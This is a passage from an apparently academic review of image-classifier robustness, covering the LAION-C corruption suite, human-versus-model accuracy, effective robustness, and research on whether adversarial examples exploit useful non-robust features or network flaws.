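The suite is useful for testing generalisation only if its distortions are new. Li and colleagues give three arguments that they are newer than those in ImageNet-C. The first is that a search of LAION for the names of ImageNet-C corruptions and related ideas easily turned up similar images. This shows that the old corruptions are familiar, but the team reports no matching search for the six new ones. Photo mosaics and glitch art also exist outside research, and the team's glitch code draws on a publicly available program.

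The second argument is that models do much worse on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes. Li and colleagues reason that if models trained on web data do much worse on one suite than another, that suite is probably further from their training data. But they chose distortions that were hard for models, and they designed the highest intensity to produce low scores, setting it so that either people or a particular network would do no better than guessing.

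An image can also be hard because too little of the object remains visible. At the highest distortion level, where stickers cover about 92% of the object, a large network reached only 14.3% accuracy even after training on this distortion, compared with 6.25% for guessing among 16 classes. The same network scored 88.2% on the luminance checkerboard without special training, even though that distortion may be rare on the web. ImageNet-C-bar controls better for difficulty because Mintun and colleagues matched its difficulty for an ordinary network to that of ImageNet-C.

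The third argument uses the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the average and spread of two image collections' features inside a network. Using features from a CLIP-trained network, Li and colleagues found a distance of about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. This is better evidence than difficulty because it compares the images directly, but it can miss small groups of images within a collection. If one in 10,000 of 400 million training images were a mosaic, the network would train on 40,000 mosaics that hardly affected the collection's average. Mintun and colleagues found that a small share of similar images can lower the error rate, so the distance to the nearest training images would be more informative.

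LAION-C is plausibly less familiar to models than ImageNet-C, particularly because its distortions are so artificial. But the evidence does not show that any of its six distortions is absent from web data.

### What training on the distortions adds

Li and colleagues also checked whether the distorted images still contain enough information to classify them. They took a large network that had learned from two billion web images and trained it further on more than 336,000 images with the LAION-C distortions.

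| Distortion | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 |

The large gains from further training show that most of the corrupted images can still be classified. They are also better evidence than the low initial scores that the corruptions were unfamiliar, because they show how much the network still had to learn about each one. If a corruption had been common in the earlier training data, further training would probably have helped less. A large gain does not prove that the corruption was new, because the network could have seen a few examples and still improved substantially.

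A network trained on LAION-C, like one trained on fog, can do well on the corruptions it has seen without learning to recognise objects as people do. Li and colleagues think the network trained on LAION-C probably relies on features that people would not use, and they recommend training on the suite only for this kind of analysis.

### People and models on the same distortions

Nineteen people classified distorted images in 11,400 trials in a darkened laboratory. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Li and colleagues used different distortions in the practice trials so that the participants could not learn the test distortions in advance. The table compares the participants' scores with the best score from any model in the main results.

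| Distortion | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Vertical lines | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Glitched | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
| Geometric shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best single model averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, compared with 55.2% for the best observers and 47.0% for the average person. Each participant completed five blocks of trials on each of only two distortions, so the 55.2% must combine several people. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%.

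These results supersede the older finding that people handle unfamiliar distortions much better than networks, at least for images like these under a time limit. But they don't show that the best models recognise objects the way people do. Agreement between the mistakes of people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 means both failed on exactly the same images. A figure in the same paper gives the range as 0.15 to 0.45, which is still far from full agreement.

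The models' lead over people is largest where the distortion hides most of the object or changes its brightness. Li and colleagues suspect that some networks use the background still visible between the stickers. If a network labels a dog correctly because some grass is visible, that counts against the cue claim, even though people did worse. Beating people on these images also gives little support to the boundary claim, which concerns images that people can recognise.

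GPT-4o had a different problem with stickers. When it was wrong, it typically named something shown on the stickers instead of the larger picture behind them.

### From corruptions to new photographs

A new corruption suite still contains altered copies of existing photographs. Success on these copies may or may not predict success on photographs that differ naturally, which is a separate question of criterion validity. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this question using 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*.

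More accurate models usually do better on every test, so Taori and colleagues first worked out how well a model should do given its ordinary accuracy. They fitted a curve $\beta$ to models without special robustness training, to predict accuracy on a new test set from accuracy on ImageNet. A model's effective robustness is the amount by which it beats this prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

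If models with 76% accuracy on ImageNet typically score 64% on a set of new photographs, a model that scores 76% on ImageNet and 67% on the new photographs has an effective robustness of 3 percentage points.

ImageNetV2 is a set of new photographs collected in much the same way as the original ImageNet test set. Effective robustness on these photographs had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on corruptions, and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. Doing better than expected on corrupted or attacked images therefore barely predicted doing better than expected on the new photographs.

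Adversarial training did seem to help on tests that score each model on its worst frame from a group of neighbouring video frames. On one such dataset, adversarially trained models were on average 6.7 points more accurate than expected from their accuracy on ordinary images. However, adversarially trained ResNet-50s were 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than normally trained ResNet-50s, because they had lost so much accuracy overall.

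Hendrycks and colleagues had been more optimistic because they found that methods that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on naturally blurry photographs from Flickr. To reconcile the two results, Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness carries over when the real change looks like the simulated one. Real blur looks like simulated blur, but new photographs of dogs differ in pose, lighting and surroundings, and blur and noise programs don't reproduce those differences.

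Of the methods Taori and colleagues tested, only training on larger and more varied datasets improved robustness to several kinds of natural change, and the benefits were small and inconsistent. The best of these models reduced the accuracy drop between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 from 8.6 points to 7.5. Another, trained on 300 million extra images, did slightly worse than its ImageNet accuracy predicted.

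### Later results with larger training sets

Training on web data later brought much larger gains in robustness with CLIP. According to Mayilvahanan and colleagues, earlier work by Fang and others attributed CLIP's robustness to which images were in its training data, rather than to the number of images or the use of captions. In 2024, Mayilvahanan's group found that CLIP trained only on natural images was about as robust on difficult and unusual photographs as CLIP trained on unfiltered data. Drawings in the training set therefore can't explain CLIP's success with photographs. But the training set may also have contained photographs with poses and backgrounds similar to those in the tests.

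Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They tested random changes, coloured geometric masks, altered objects, ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and measured how often a change made a model mislabel an image it had labelled correctly. A tenfold increase in training data was associated with a drop of 3.2 percentage points in this failure rate, and a tenfold increase in model size was associated with a drop of 13.4 points.

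Those two figures overlap because larger models also tended to have more training data. Still, the amount of data was clearly not decisive. The largest DINOv2 network, trained on a carefully selected collection, had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on roughly 155 times as many images came close.

This comparison doesn't separate generalisation from familiarity, because the team did not remove images resembling the tests from each model's training data. A smaller experiment with ResNet-50s comes closer to separating them. Training on images covered by geometric masks helped with masks of other shapes, but not with masks in new colours. People, by contrast, were more than 93% accurate at every mask strength tested, although only six took part and they chose from just ten classes.

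### What a checker should ask for

A checker should first ask which images the model learned from, including any used before the final training on ImageNet. If the collection is available, the checker should search it for images with the same corruption, whatever objects they show. A search only for near copies of the test images would miss, for example, a different photo of a cat in fog. If the developers do not disclose the collection, a high score on blur, noise or compression can show that the model handles such damage, but not that it generalised to damage it had never seen.

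Anyone checking also needs a full list of augmentations with sample images, because names can hide resemblances, such as that between "shift" and "motion blur". Minimal sample distance can help find resemblances that are hard to see, but it missed at least one apparent match. Mintun and colleagues found that it placed one kind of noise far from impulse noise, though the two are conceptually similar.

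Finally, the checker should test the model on a whole family of corruptions that its developers did not use for training or tuning. Training on one kind of blur and testing on another would be too easy a test. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026), for example, adds resampling and geometric changes to the usual corruptions, and its main finding is that vision-language models are highly sensitive to these additions.

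The new corruptions should be about as hard as the familiar ones for an ordinary network, and people should still be able to recognise the objects. An evaluator can then compare the model's improvement over that network on both sets, as in the ImageNet-C-bar table. If the model cuts errors by nine points on the familiar corruptions but by one on the new ones, as happened with Patch Gaussian, most of its apparent robustness is specific to the familiar corruptions.

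## Finding out which features an adversarial attack changes

When an attack makes a classifier call a dog a frog, it may have added a faint pattern that the network uses to recognize frogs and that does help to tell them from dogs, or it may have exploited a flaw in the network unrelated to either animal. Reliance on the pattern would count against the cue claim, since people don't use such patterns. A flaw would reveal little about how the network classifies ordinary photographs. Robust accuracy is the same in both cases, so researchers have designed experiments to tell them apart.

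### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks work because networks learn faint patterns that genuinely predict labels. They define a feature as any calculation that turns an image into a single number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. For a task with two classes, let the label $y$ be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, and scale each feature $f$ to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label:

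$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\big[y \cdot f(x)\big] \ge \rho, \quad \rho > 0$$

It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change to each image:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma, \quad \gamma > 0$$

A non-robust feature is useful on unaltered images, but an attacker can destroy or reverse its agreement with the label. Suppose a feature $f$ is +1 or −1 on each unaltered photograph and matches the label $y$ on 90% of them. Its usefulness, the average of $y \cdot f$, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. If the worst allowed change lowers $y \cdot f$ by 0.3 on every image, the average is still 0.5 and the feature is robust. Another feature matches the label on 80% of photographs, for a usefulness of 0.6, but the worst change lowers it by 1.5. The average falls to −0.9, so this feature is non-robust and, on average,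 indicates the wrong label after the attack.

These definitions don't refer to human perception. In the earlier example, the redness of the collar is a robustly useful feature, although it is not a property of dogs. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to humans, but that is a separate claim that depends on how the altered images look to people.

A simplified case from the same paper shows why ordinary training would pick up fragile patterns. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, snout length and the strength of a faint pixel pattern. Snout length averages +1 for dogs and −1 for cats, with a variance of 1. The pattern averages +0.1 for dogs and −0.1 for cats, with a variance of 0.01. Both numbers separate the classes equally well, because the dog and cat averages are two standard deviations apart for each. The most accurate classifier weights each number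 by its average for dogs divided by its variance, which gives 1 for snout length and 10 for the pattern. A typical dog scores 1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1 = 2. Lowering the snout length by 0.25 reduces the score to 1.75, but lowering the pattern by 0.25 reduces it to −0.5, which is negative, so the classifier answers "cat".

Ilyas and colleagues proved that for small limits in the L2 norm, adversarial training makes the classifier behave as if each variance $\sigma^2$ were larger:

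$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

Here $\lambda$ shrinks as epsilon grows. With $\lambda = 10$, the weights in the example become about 0.84 and 0.73. A typical dog now scores 0.91, and lowering the pattern by 0.25 reduces that score by only 0.18. But clean accuracy drops from 92% to 86%, because the classifier relies much less on a pattern that was as informative as snout length. This is one possible reason for the losses Bunzel measured in adversarially trained models.

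The pattern in this example is fragile only because it is small when measured by the norm people chose for the test. Ilyas and colleagues therefore call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon".

### A dataset that makes ordinary training more robust

The theory predicts that ordinary training should produce a robust network if fragile patterns no longer predict the labels. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 by building a "robust" dataset:

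1. They adversarially trained a ResNet-50 with an L2 limit of 0.5.
2. They took a training image, say a dog, and recorded the values in the network's last hidden layer.
3. They took another training image at random, say a truck, and adjusted its pixels over 1,000 steps until it gave nearly the same hidden values as the dog.
4. They labelled the result "dog" and did the same for every other training image.
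5. They trained a new network on these images in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test images.

The features that the first network uses now match the label "dog". If step 3 does not change the other patterns in the image, they should still come from the truck. Those patterns should not predict the label, because the team chose the starting images at random.

For comparison, the team built a "non-robust" dataset by the same procedure, but with an ordinary network in step 1. Each resulting image looks more like its starting image, so one labelled "dog" may look like a truck.

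| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 limit 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Ordinary, robust dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Ordinary, non-robust dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training gave 48.20% accuracy under attack with one set of training images and 4.49% with another, so it doesn't always produce a fragile network. A weak attack probably doesn't explain the higher figure, because running PGD for up to 2,500 steps and trying a second attack lowered it by no more than two points. Networks with other designs gave similar results, so the images did not simply encode the first network's weights.

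Even so, at the 0.5 limit, the new network trained on the robust dataset had less than a third of the first network's robust accuracy. Part of the loss came from the difference between the processed images and normal ones. At the 0.25 limit, the new network scored 62.49% on test images that the team had processed in the same way, but about 48% on the originals.

### Wrong labels that teach the right answers

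The best-known experiment in the paper uses adversarial images as training data. For each CIFAR-10 training image, Ilyas and colleagues chose a target class and used 100 steps of PGD to alter the image, within an L2 limit of 0.5, so that an ordinary ResNet-50 would classify it as that class. They then relabelled the image with the target. An image of a dog that the network classified as a frog got the label "frog", although it still looked like a dog to a person. They trained a new network on these relabelled images alone and tested it on unmodified photographs with the correct labels.

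One version of the experiment used random target classes, so an animal's visible shape barely predicted its new label. In the other version, each class was relabeled as the next one on the list, so all dogs were labeled frogs. Shape then perfectly predicted the wrong label, and a network that learned to classify by shape would call the test dogs frogs and score close to zero.

| Training images | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Accuracy on nine broad ImageNet classes |
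|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Adversarial images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The CIFAR-10 results are easier to interpret because guessing would score 10%. In the ImageNet set, 118 of the 203 original classes are dog breeds, so a network that always predicted "dog" would score about 58% if every class had the same number of test images.

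The faint changes must have carried information about the target classes that also holds for ordinary photographs, because a network could not have learned to recognise new images from patterns found only in one training set. The two CIFAR-10 networks also scored 55% and 44% on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set.

The next-class version also shows that networks can learn fragile patterns even when visible cues predict the training labels perfectly. In that version, the network gave the correct label for 43.7% of test images and the next class on the list for only 16.2%. The team repeated the procedure with adversarial images made for an adversarially trained network, whose answers depend less on fragile patterns. A network trained on these images gave the correct label for 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%, so it had mostly learned the visible shapes.

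These experiments show that fragile patterns can be enough to recognise many images. They do not show how much an ordinary network relies on those patterns when it also has visible cues that match the correct labels. The relabelling results are compatible with a network that reaches 95.3% mainly through shape and uses faint patterns for the hardest images, in which case the cue claim is nearly true of it on ordinary photographs. They are also compatible with a network that mainly uses faint patterns, in which case the claim is false.

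Szegedy and his co-authors had found that attacks on one network also mislead others. The same idea could explain this, because networks that learn the same fragile patterns should fail on the same images. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on next-class images made for a ResNet-50. Consistent with this explanation, normally trained versions of the designs that learned more from those images were also more vulnerable to attacks made for the ResNet-50.

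### Replies from other researchers

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) collects several replies to Ilyas and colleagues, along with their answers. One reply linked the findings to errors on noisy images. Other respondents questioned whether the altered images contained what Ilyas and colleagues believed they did.

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) examined whether the attacks had also slightly changed robust features. If they had made a dog look slightly more like a frog, a new network could have learned from that change. Ilyas and colleagues report that Goh found this leakage accounted for a small amount of test accuracy in the random version. Leakage is a poor explanation for the next-class version, where the much stronger visible cues point to the wrong label.

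Goh also showed, in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), that the definitions cover different kinds of pattern. A fragile feature might combine many weak patterns that predict the label only together, or it might mix a robust feature, such as snout shape, with a useless pattern that an attacker can easily change. The mixture would count as useful and non-robust, but its fragile part would contain no information about dogs. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definitions allow this, but reply that such mixtures can't explain the relabelling results. If attacks had changed only useless patterns, the new networks would have learned nothing that helped on ordinary photographs.

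Another objection, from *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, is that the new network may simply copy the old one, as in distillation, where one network is trained to reproduce another. The old network gave every altered image its new label, so the images are a record of its behaviour. Ilyas and colleagues answer that the new network can't have copied weights, because the experiment also works between networks of different designs. If it copied features instead, they argue, those features must have been useful, which is what they claim.

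Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial images that seem to carry no useful features. His attack pushes one network towards the target label while keeping a group of other networks, trained in the same way, on the correct label. It therefore avoids any pattern that the whole group uses. A network trained on these images with their target labels does not learn to classify ordinary photographs. In a later replication, its accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with next-class targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary adversarial images.

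These results help answer the copying objection, because Nakkiran's images also reflect the attacked network's behaviour, yet a network trained on them learns almost nothing. But they also show that attacks don't need useful features. Ilyas and colleagues accept this and say their findings never ruled out other causes. They still claim that useful fragile features exist, and that networks will stay vulnerable unless training discourages them from using these features.

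Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, asked whether the fragile patterns are useful for anything except assigning labels. They tested robust and non-robust features in four kinds of learning: ordinary classification, filling in hidden parts of an image, matching altered copies of the same image, and removing noise. The overall score for each kind of feature was the lowest of its four scores. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. For classification alone, the values they list for comparison are almost equal, 0.854 and 0.823.

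People use a dog's shape to recognise it, to guess where its hidden legs are, and to find the same dog in another picture. A pattern that helps only with labels lacks these other uses, which is good evidence that fragile patterns differ from the cues people use. The patterns can still be real features of the image. For example, a hospital stamp in the corner of an X-ray is part of the image and can predict a diagnosis, even if it is useless for everything else.

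### The ensemble distance

If some attacks change useful features and others exploit flaws, a tester needs to know which kind caused a given error. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) propose a measure for this in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They train the network under attack and four more that differ only in their random starting weights. Networks trained in the same way tend to learn similar features, so an attack that changes a useful feature should also affect the other four, while an attack that exploits a flaw in one network should leave the others' answers almost unchanged.

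For each altered image, they average the class probabilities of the four other networks, $\tilde f$, and do the same for the original. The Jensen–Shannon distance between the two lists of probabilities is zero if they are identical and grows as they diverge. The ensemble distance divides this by $\rho$, the average distance between ordinary images from the original class and the target class:

$$\text{JS}_\Delta = \frac{\text{JS}\big(\tilde f(x_{\text{src}}) \,\Vert\, \tilde f(x_{\text{adv}})\big)}{\rho_{\,y_{\text{src}},\,y_{\text{adv}}}}$$

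Suppose the other networks' outputs for real dogs and real frogs differ by 0.8 on average. If their outputs for an altered dog image and its original differ by 0.76, the ensemble distance is 0.76/0.8, or 0.95, and the alteration has affected these networks almost as much as replacing the dog with a frog would. If the outputs differ by 0.04, the ensemble distance is 0.05. Crawford and colleagues call images with ensemble distances close to zero adversarial bugs.

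To check that the measure separates two kinds of attack, they took CIFAR-10 images altered by either an ordinary PGD attack with an epsilon of 16/255 or Nakkiran's method. They then applied mild random changes to these images: flips, crops, rotations of up to two degrees and slight shifts in colour. The attacked network had seen all of these changes in training.

| Attack | Keeps the target label after the random changes | Returns to the original label |
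|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 95.1% | 4.5% |
| Nakkiran's non-transferable attack | 3.9% | 85.7% |

The ordinary attack adds something that survives cropping and tilting, as a real image feature would, but most of the non-transferable attacks fail when the image shifts slightly. The 85.7% also supports the earlier point about competence, because on those images the network can still recognise the object once a slight change removes the exact pixel pattern that misled it.

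Crawford and colleagues then measured the ensemble distance of successful PGD attacks on several networks trained with ordinary training, adversarial training or sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). SAM looks for weights that still give a low loss after they are changed slightly.

| Training | Epsilon | Robust accuracy | Successful attacks with an ensemble distance below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% |
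| Ordinary | 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% |
| Ordinary | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1% | 27.8% |
| SAM | 3/255 | 7.5% | 16.2% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 3.5% |

Weak attacks mostly exploit bugs, and strong ones mostly change shared features. At the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255, almost every successful attack on the ordinary network changed features that the other networks also used, but more than a third of the successful attacks on the adversarially trained network hardly affected the others. RobustBench mainly ranks adversarially trained networks, so a good part of their remaining errors may be weak evidence of which cues they normally use.

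The SAM results show that a better robustness score need not mean better cues. SAM removed many of the bugs, raising robust accuracy at 1/255 by 12.6 points, but it did not make the shared features harder to alter. The change needed to alter them averaged about 0.013, or three brightness steps, which was no larger than for the ordinary network. Adversarial training increased it to 0.051, or 13 steps.

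Crawford and colleagues also re-examined the "robust" dataset. In their replication, a network trained on it had 42.2% robust accuracy at 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255, where the adversarially trained network had 61.6%. Only 9.6% of successful attacks at 8/255 had an ensemble distance below 0.10, so bugs don't seem to explain most of the difference, as the researchers had expected they would. Ordinary training apparently produced fragile features again from images that were supposed to contain only robust ones. The dataset therefore doesn't separate the two kinds of feature as cleanly as Ilyas and colleagues intended.

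The distance has weaknesses as a test. Its values run continuously from zero upwards, so 0.10 is just a convenient cut-off. An attack on a genuine feature looks like a bug if only one of the five networks has learned that feature. If all five networks share a flaw because they have the same design, an attack on that flaw looks like a change to a real feature.

### Fragile patterns in medical images

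Fragile patterns also appear to be useful for classifying images outside CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment with random targets on five sets of medical images. Networks trained only on the relabelled images did much better than chance on all five sets. They reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides, compared with 11% for guessing, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, compared with 50%. These accuracies are averages over classes, so common diagnoses don't dominate them. Because the targets were random, leakage of robust features may have contributed a little to the results.

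The team also compared ordinary networks with adversarially trained ones, on clean images and on images with corruptions such as blur and noise.

| Images | Ordinary, clean | Adversarially trained, clean | Ordinary, corrupted | Adversarially trained, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides (PathMNIST) | 88.55% | 76.08% | 24.89% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans (OctMNIST) | 82.90% | 72.60% | 27.72% | 60.90% |

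Networks that could use fragile patterns did better on clean images and much worse on corrupted ones. The exception was chest X-rays, where adversarial training did not improve results on corrupted images. All the images were only 32 pixels wide, and the corruptions were artificial.

Evidence that a network relies on patterns people cannot see weakens the claim that it has learned the concept "dog" more than it weakens the claim that it can detect a disease in medical images. People apply the label "dog" using only what they can see, whereas a pattern that no pathologist can see might be a real sign of disease.

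### Fragile patterns that mislead without an attack

Ilyas and colleagues treated fragile patterns as helpful on ordinary images. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that these patterns can also cause errors on unaltered images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs. Both networks were right on 66.14% of the photographs and both were wrong on 19.57%. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.00%, and the adversarially trained network alone was right on 4.28%. Zhang and colleagues call this last group the jammed set. It made up between 4.3% and 5.0% of the photographs for other networks with a similar level of adversarial training.

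The researchers suspected that fine detail had misled the ordinary network on the jammed set of photographs. Filtering it out raised the network's accuracy on that set from zero to 31.8%. The same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on photographs that both networks had labelled correctly.

Some of this recovery would happen even without a misleading pattern, because the jammed set contains only photographs that the ordinary network got wrong. Any change to its answers there can only raise its accuracy. Two ordinary networks with different starting weights would also disagree on some photographs, and running the same tests on those photographs would give a baseline for the recovery.

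Zhang and colleagues also moved the fine detail of jammed photographs onto other pictures. Only 0.17% of those pictures took on the wrong label, so the detail is misleading only in combination with its original picture. When the researchers cropped 2% from the edges, about a third of the jammed photographs left that set, but nearly as many others joined it. This suggests that the errors come more from unstable answers near the boundary between classes than from a fixed set of misleading photographs. In either case, trimming a narrow border doesn't change what a picture shows, so the boundary claim fails on some ordinary photographs for the same kind of reason as it does under attack.

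### Storing more features than there are dimensions

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest how networks might use sensible features and still be easy to attack. A hidden layer with 20 values can store 20 features without overlap, each as its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. It can store many more if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. This usually causes little trouble because only a few features are present in any one image, and the network can learn to ignore weak signals.

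An attacker can make the weak signals add up. If feature $i$ has an overlap of $\epsilon_i$ with the target feature, and the attacker activates it by $\delta_i$, the target rises by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m} \delta_i\,\epsilon_i.$$

Suppose the direction for "frog" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 50 other features, and an attack activates each of them by 0.2. Each feature then adds 0.02 to "frog", for a total of 1.0, which could be as much as a real frog would add. This is similar to Goodfellow's explanation, in which thousands of small pixel changes add up, except that here the small changes are in features inside the network.

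Gorton and Lewis tested this on small artificial networks, where they could measure superposition exactly. The networks compressed 100 input features into 20 hidden values and then reconstructed them. Gorton and Lewis varied how often each feature was present, from always to one time in ten. When features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension and became more vulnerable to attack, although vulnerability dipped temporarily when the networks arranged their features in opposite pairs. They then trained similar networks adversarially. These stored fewer features per dimension, and in one comparison an ordinary network had about twice as much overlap between features as an adversarially trained one.

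The evidence for real image classifiers is weaker, because nobody can set their superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis compared ResNet-18s with different amounts of adversarial training. They measured superposition indirectly with a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network trained to rebuild the classifier's hidden values from a small number of features at a time. The autoencoder rebuilt these values with smaller errors for more robust classifiers, as expected if their features overlapped less. In the last group of layers, PGD images activated about 2.8 times as many of the autoencoder's features as clean images did. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measures are proxies and that adversarial examples may also have other causes.

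On this account, a network might recognise dogs by their muzzles and ears and still fail under attack, because the attack activates the "muzzle" direction through dozens of unrelated features. The cue claim could then be true of ordinary photographs. The representation claim would be partly true, since the internal state exists and drives the answer, but that state also responds to things other than muzzles.

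### Internal detectors under attack

Researchers can use a linear probe to test how an attack affects a network's internal states. They train the probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of one layer's hidden values, to detect a concept such as "yellow" or "round". They then attack an image and check whether the probe's output changes.

In a small preliminary experiment, an attack made a CLIP-based classifier of fruit and vegetables label a picture of a lemon as a tomato. In the last layer, the output of the probe for an oval shape fell during the attack, and the output of the probe for a sphere rose. The sphere probe's output stayed the same in the first layer and a middle layer. When the attack changed the label from lemon to banana, which is also yellow, the output of the probe for "yellow" did not change in any layer tested.

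The attack seems to have replaced the lemon's properties with a tomato's, but only late in the network. If the same happened with dogs, an early state for pointed ears might survive an attack while the final answer changed. That would support the limited claim that the early layers represent pointed ears, though this state would no longer determine the answer.

However, the lemon result could have a simpler explanation. Most round items in a small collection of fruit and vegetables may belong to a few classes, so a probe trained to detect spheres may partly detect tomatoes. Its score would then have to rise in the last layer of any network that classified the image as a tomato. The experimenters doubted that their probes measured only the intended concepts. A better test would include round and oval examples of the same fruit.

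Even a good probe shows only that a layer contains information about a concept. The claim that the network represents the concept also requires that this information affect the network's answer. To test this, researchers could restore the layer's original "oval" value while the network processes the attacked lemon image and see whether it answers "lemon" again.

### Artefacts and real properties

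The patterns in the relabelled images are invisible to people, yet they predict the labels of new photographs. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, points out that such a pattern could still be an artefact, meaning a predictive pattern produced by the way a device or a brain processes its input. A lens flare, for example, shows where the light in a photograph came from but is not an object in the scene. Buckner also describes a forest in Germany where flickering sunlight used to trigger his visual migraines. While he lived there, the jagged shape in his vision was a perfect sign that he was cycling through that forest, even though it wasn't a property of the forest.

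Other patterns may be real but invisible to people. Many animals have a type of colour receptor that people lack, and bird plumage that looks dull to people can have strong contrasts for them. So a pattern that people can't see isn't necessarily an artefact of the network.

Buckner connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date is both green and grue, so the observations alone don't explain why people expect future emeralds to be green. Quine answered that evolution had shaped people to notice properties useful for prediction. Buckner accepts this as a reason to trust human ideas of similarity, but it doesn't show that properties people fail to notice are useless for prediction.

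Buckner proposes three ways to tell artefacts from real properties. Researchers can classify the patterns and find out which design choices produce them, as they did with checkerboard marks in computer-generated pictures. They can look for the same pattern with very different methods, since an artefact of one method is unlikely to turn up in all of them. They can also intervene, just as migraine medicine would have removed the shape from Buckner's vision without changing anything in the forest.

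Experiments so far only partly show whether fragile patterns are real properties of the photographed objects or artefacts. Ilyas and colleagues found that the patterns carry over between network designs, but all those networks learned from the same photographs. Crawford's ensemble is a weaker check on artefacts because its networks share a design as well as training photographs. Researchers could learn more by photographing the same dogs with several cameras and saving the pictures in several formats. If a pattern persists across cameras and formats, it is probably a property of dogs, such as the fine structure of their fur. A pattern that changes with the camera or file format is an artefact, even if it predicted "dog" perfectly in the original collection.

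The result of this experiment would make little difference to the cue claim. A network that depends on a pattern people can't see is not using the properties people use, whether the pattern comes from fur or from a camera. The claim could still be true only if the network relied mainly on visible cues and the attacks exploited bugs or overlapping features.

Whether an internal state represents dogs depends on which features the attack changes. A state that responds to the fine structure of fur represents part of a dog, though not a part people would name. But if the state responds to a camera artefact, it doesn't represent dogs, even if it makes the classifier answer "dog", and it would probably fail on pictures from a different camera.

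## Testing reliance on texture, shape and fine detail

Shortcut learning happens when a network learns to assign a label using a cue that accompanies the label in the training images but does not make the label correct. The red collar was an invented example, but *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) describes a real one, in which researchers added a single pixel to images of handwritten digits, and the pixel's position indicated the correct digit. Training only lowers the loss, and using the pixel lowers it as well as using the digit's shape does. A network trained on these images does badly when the pixel is removed.

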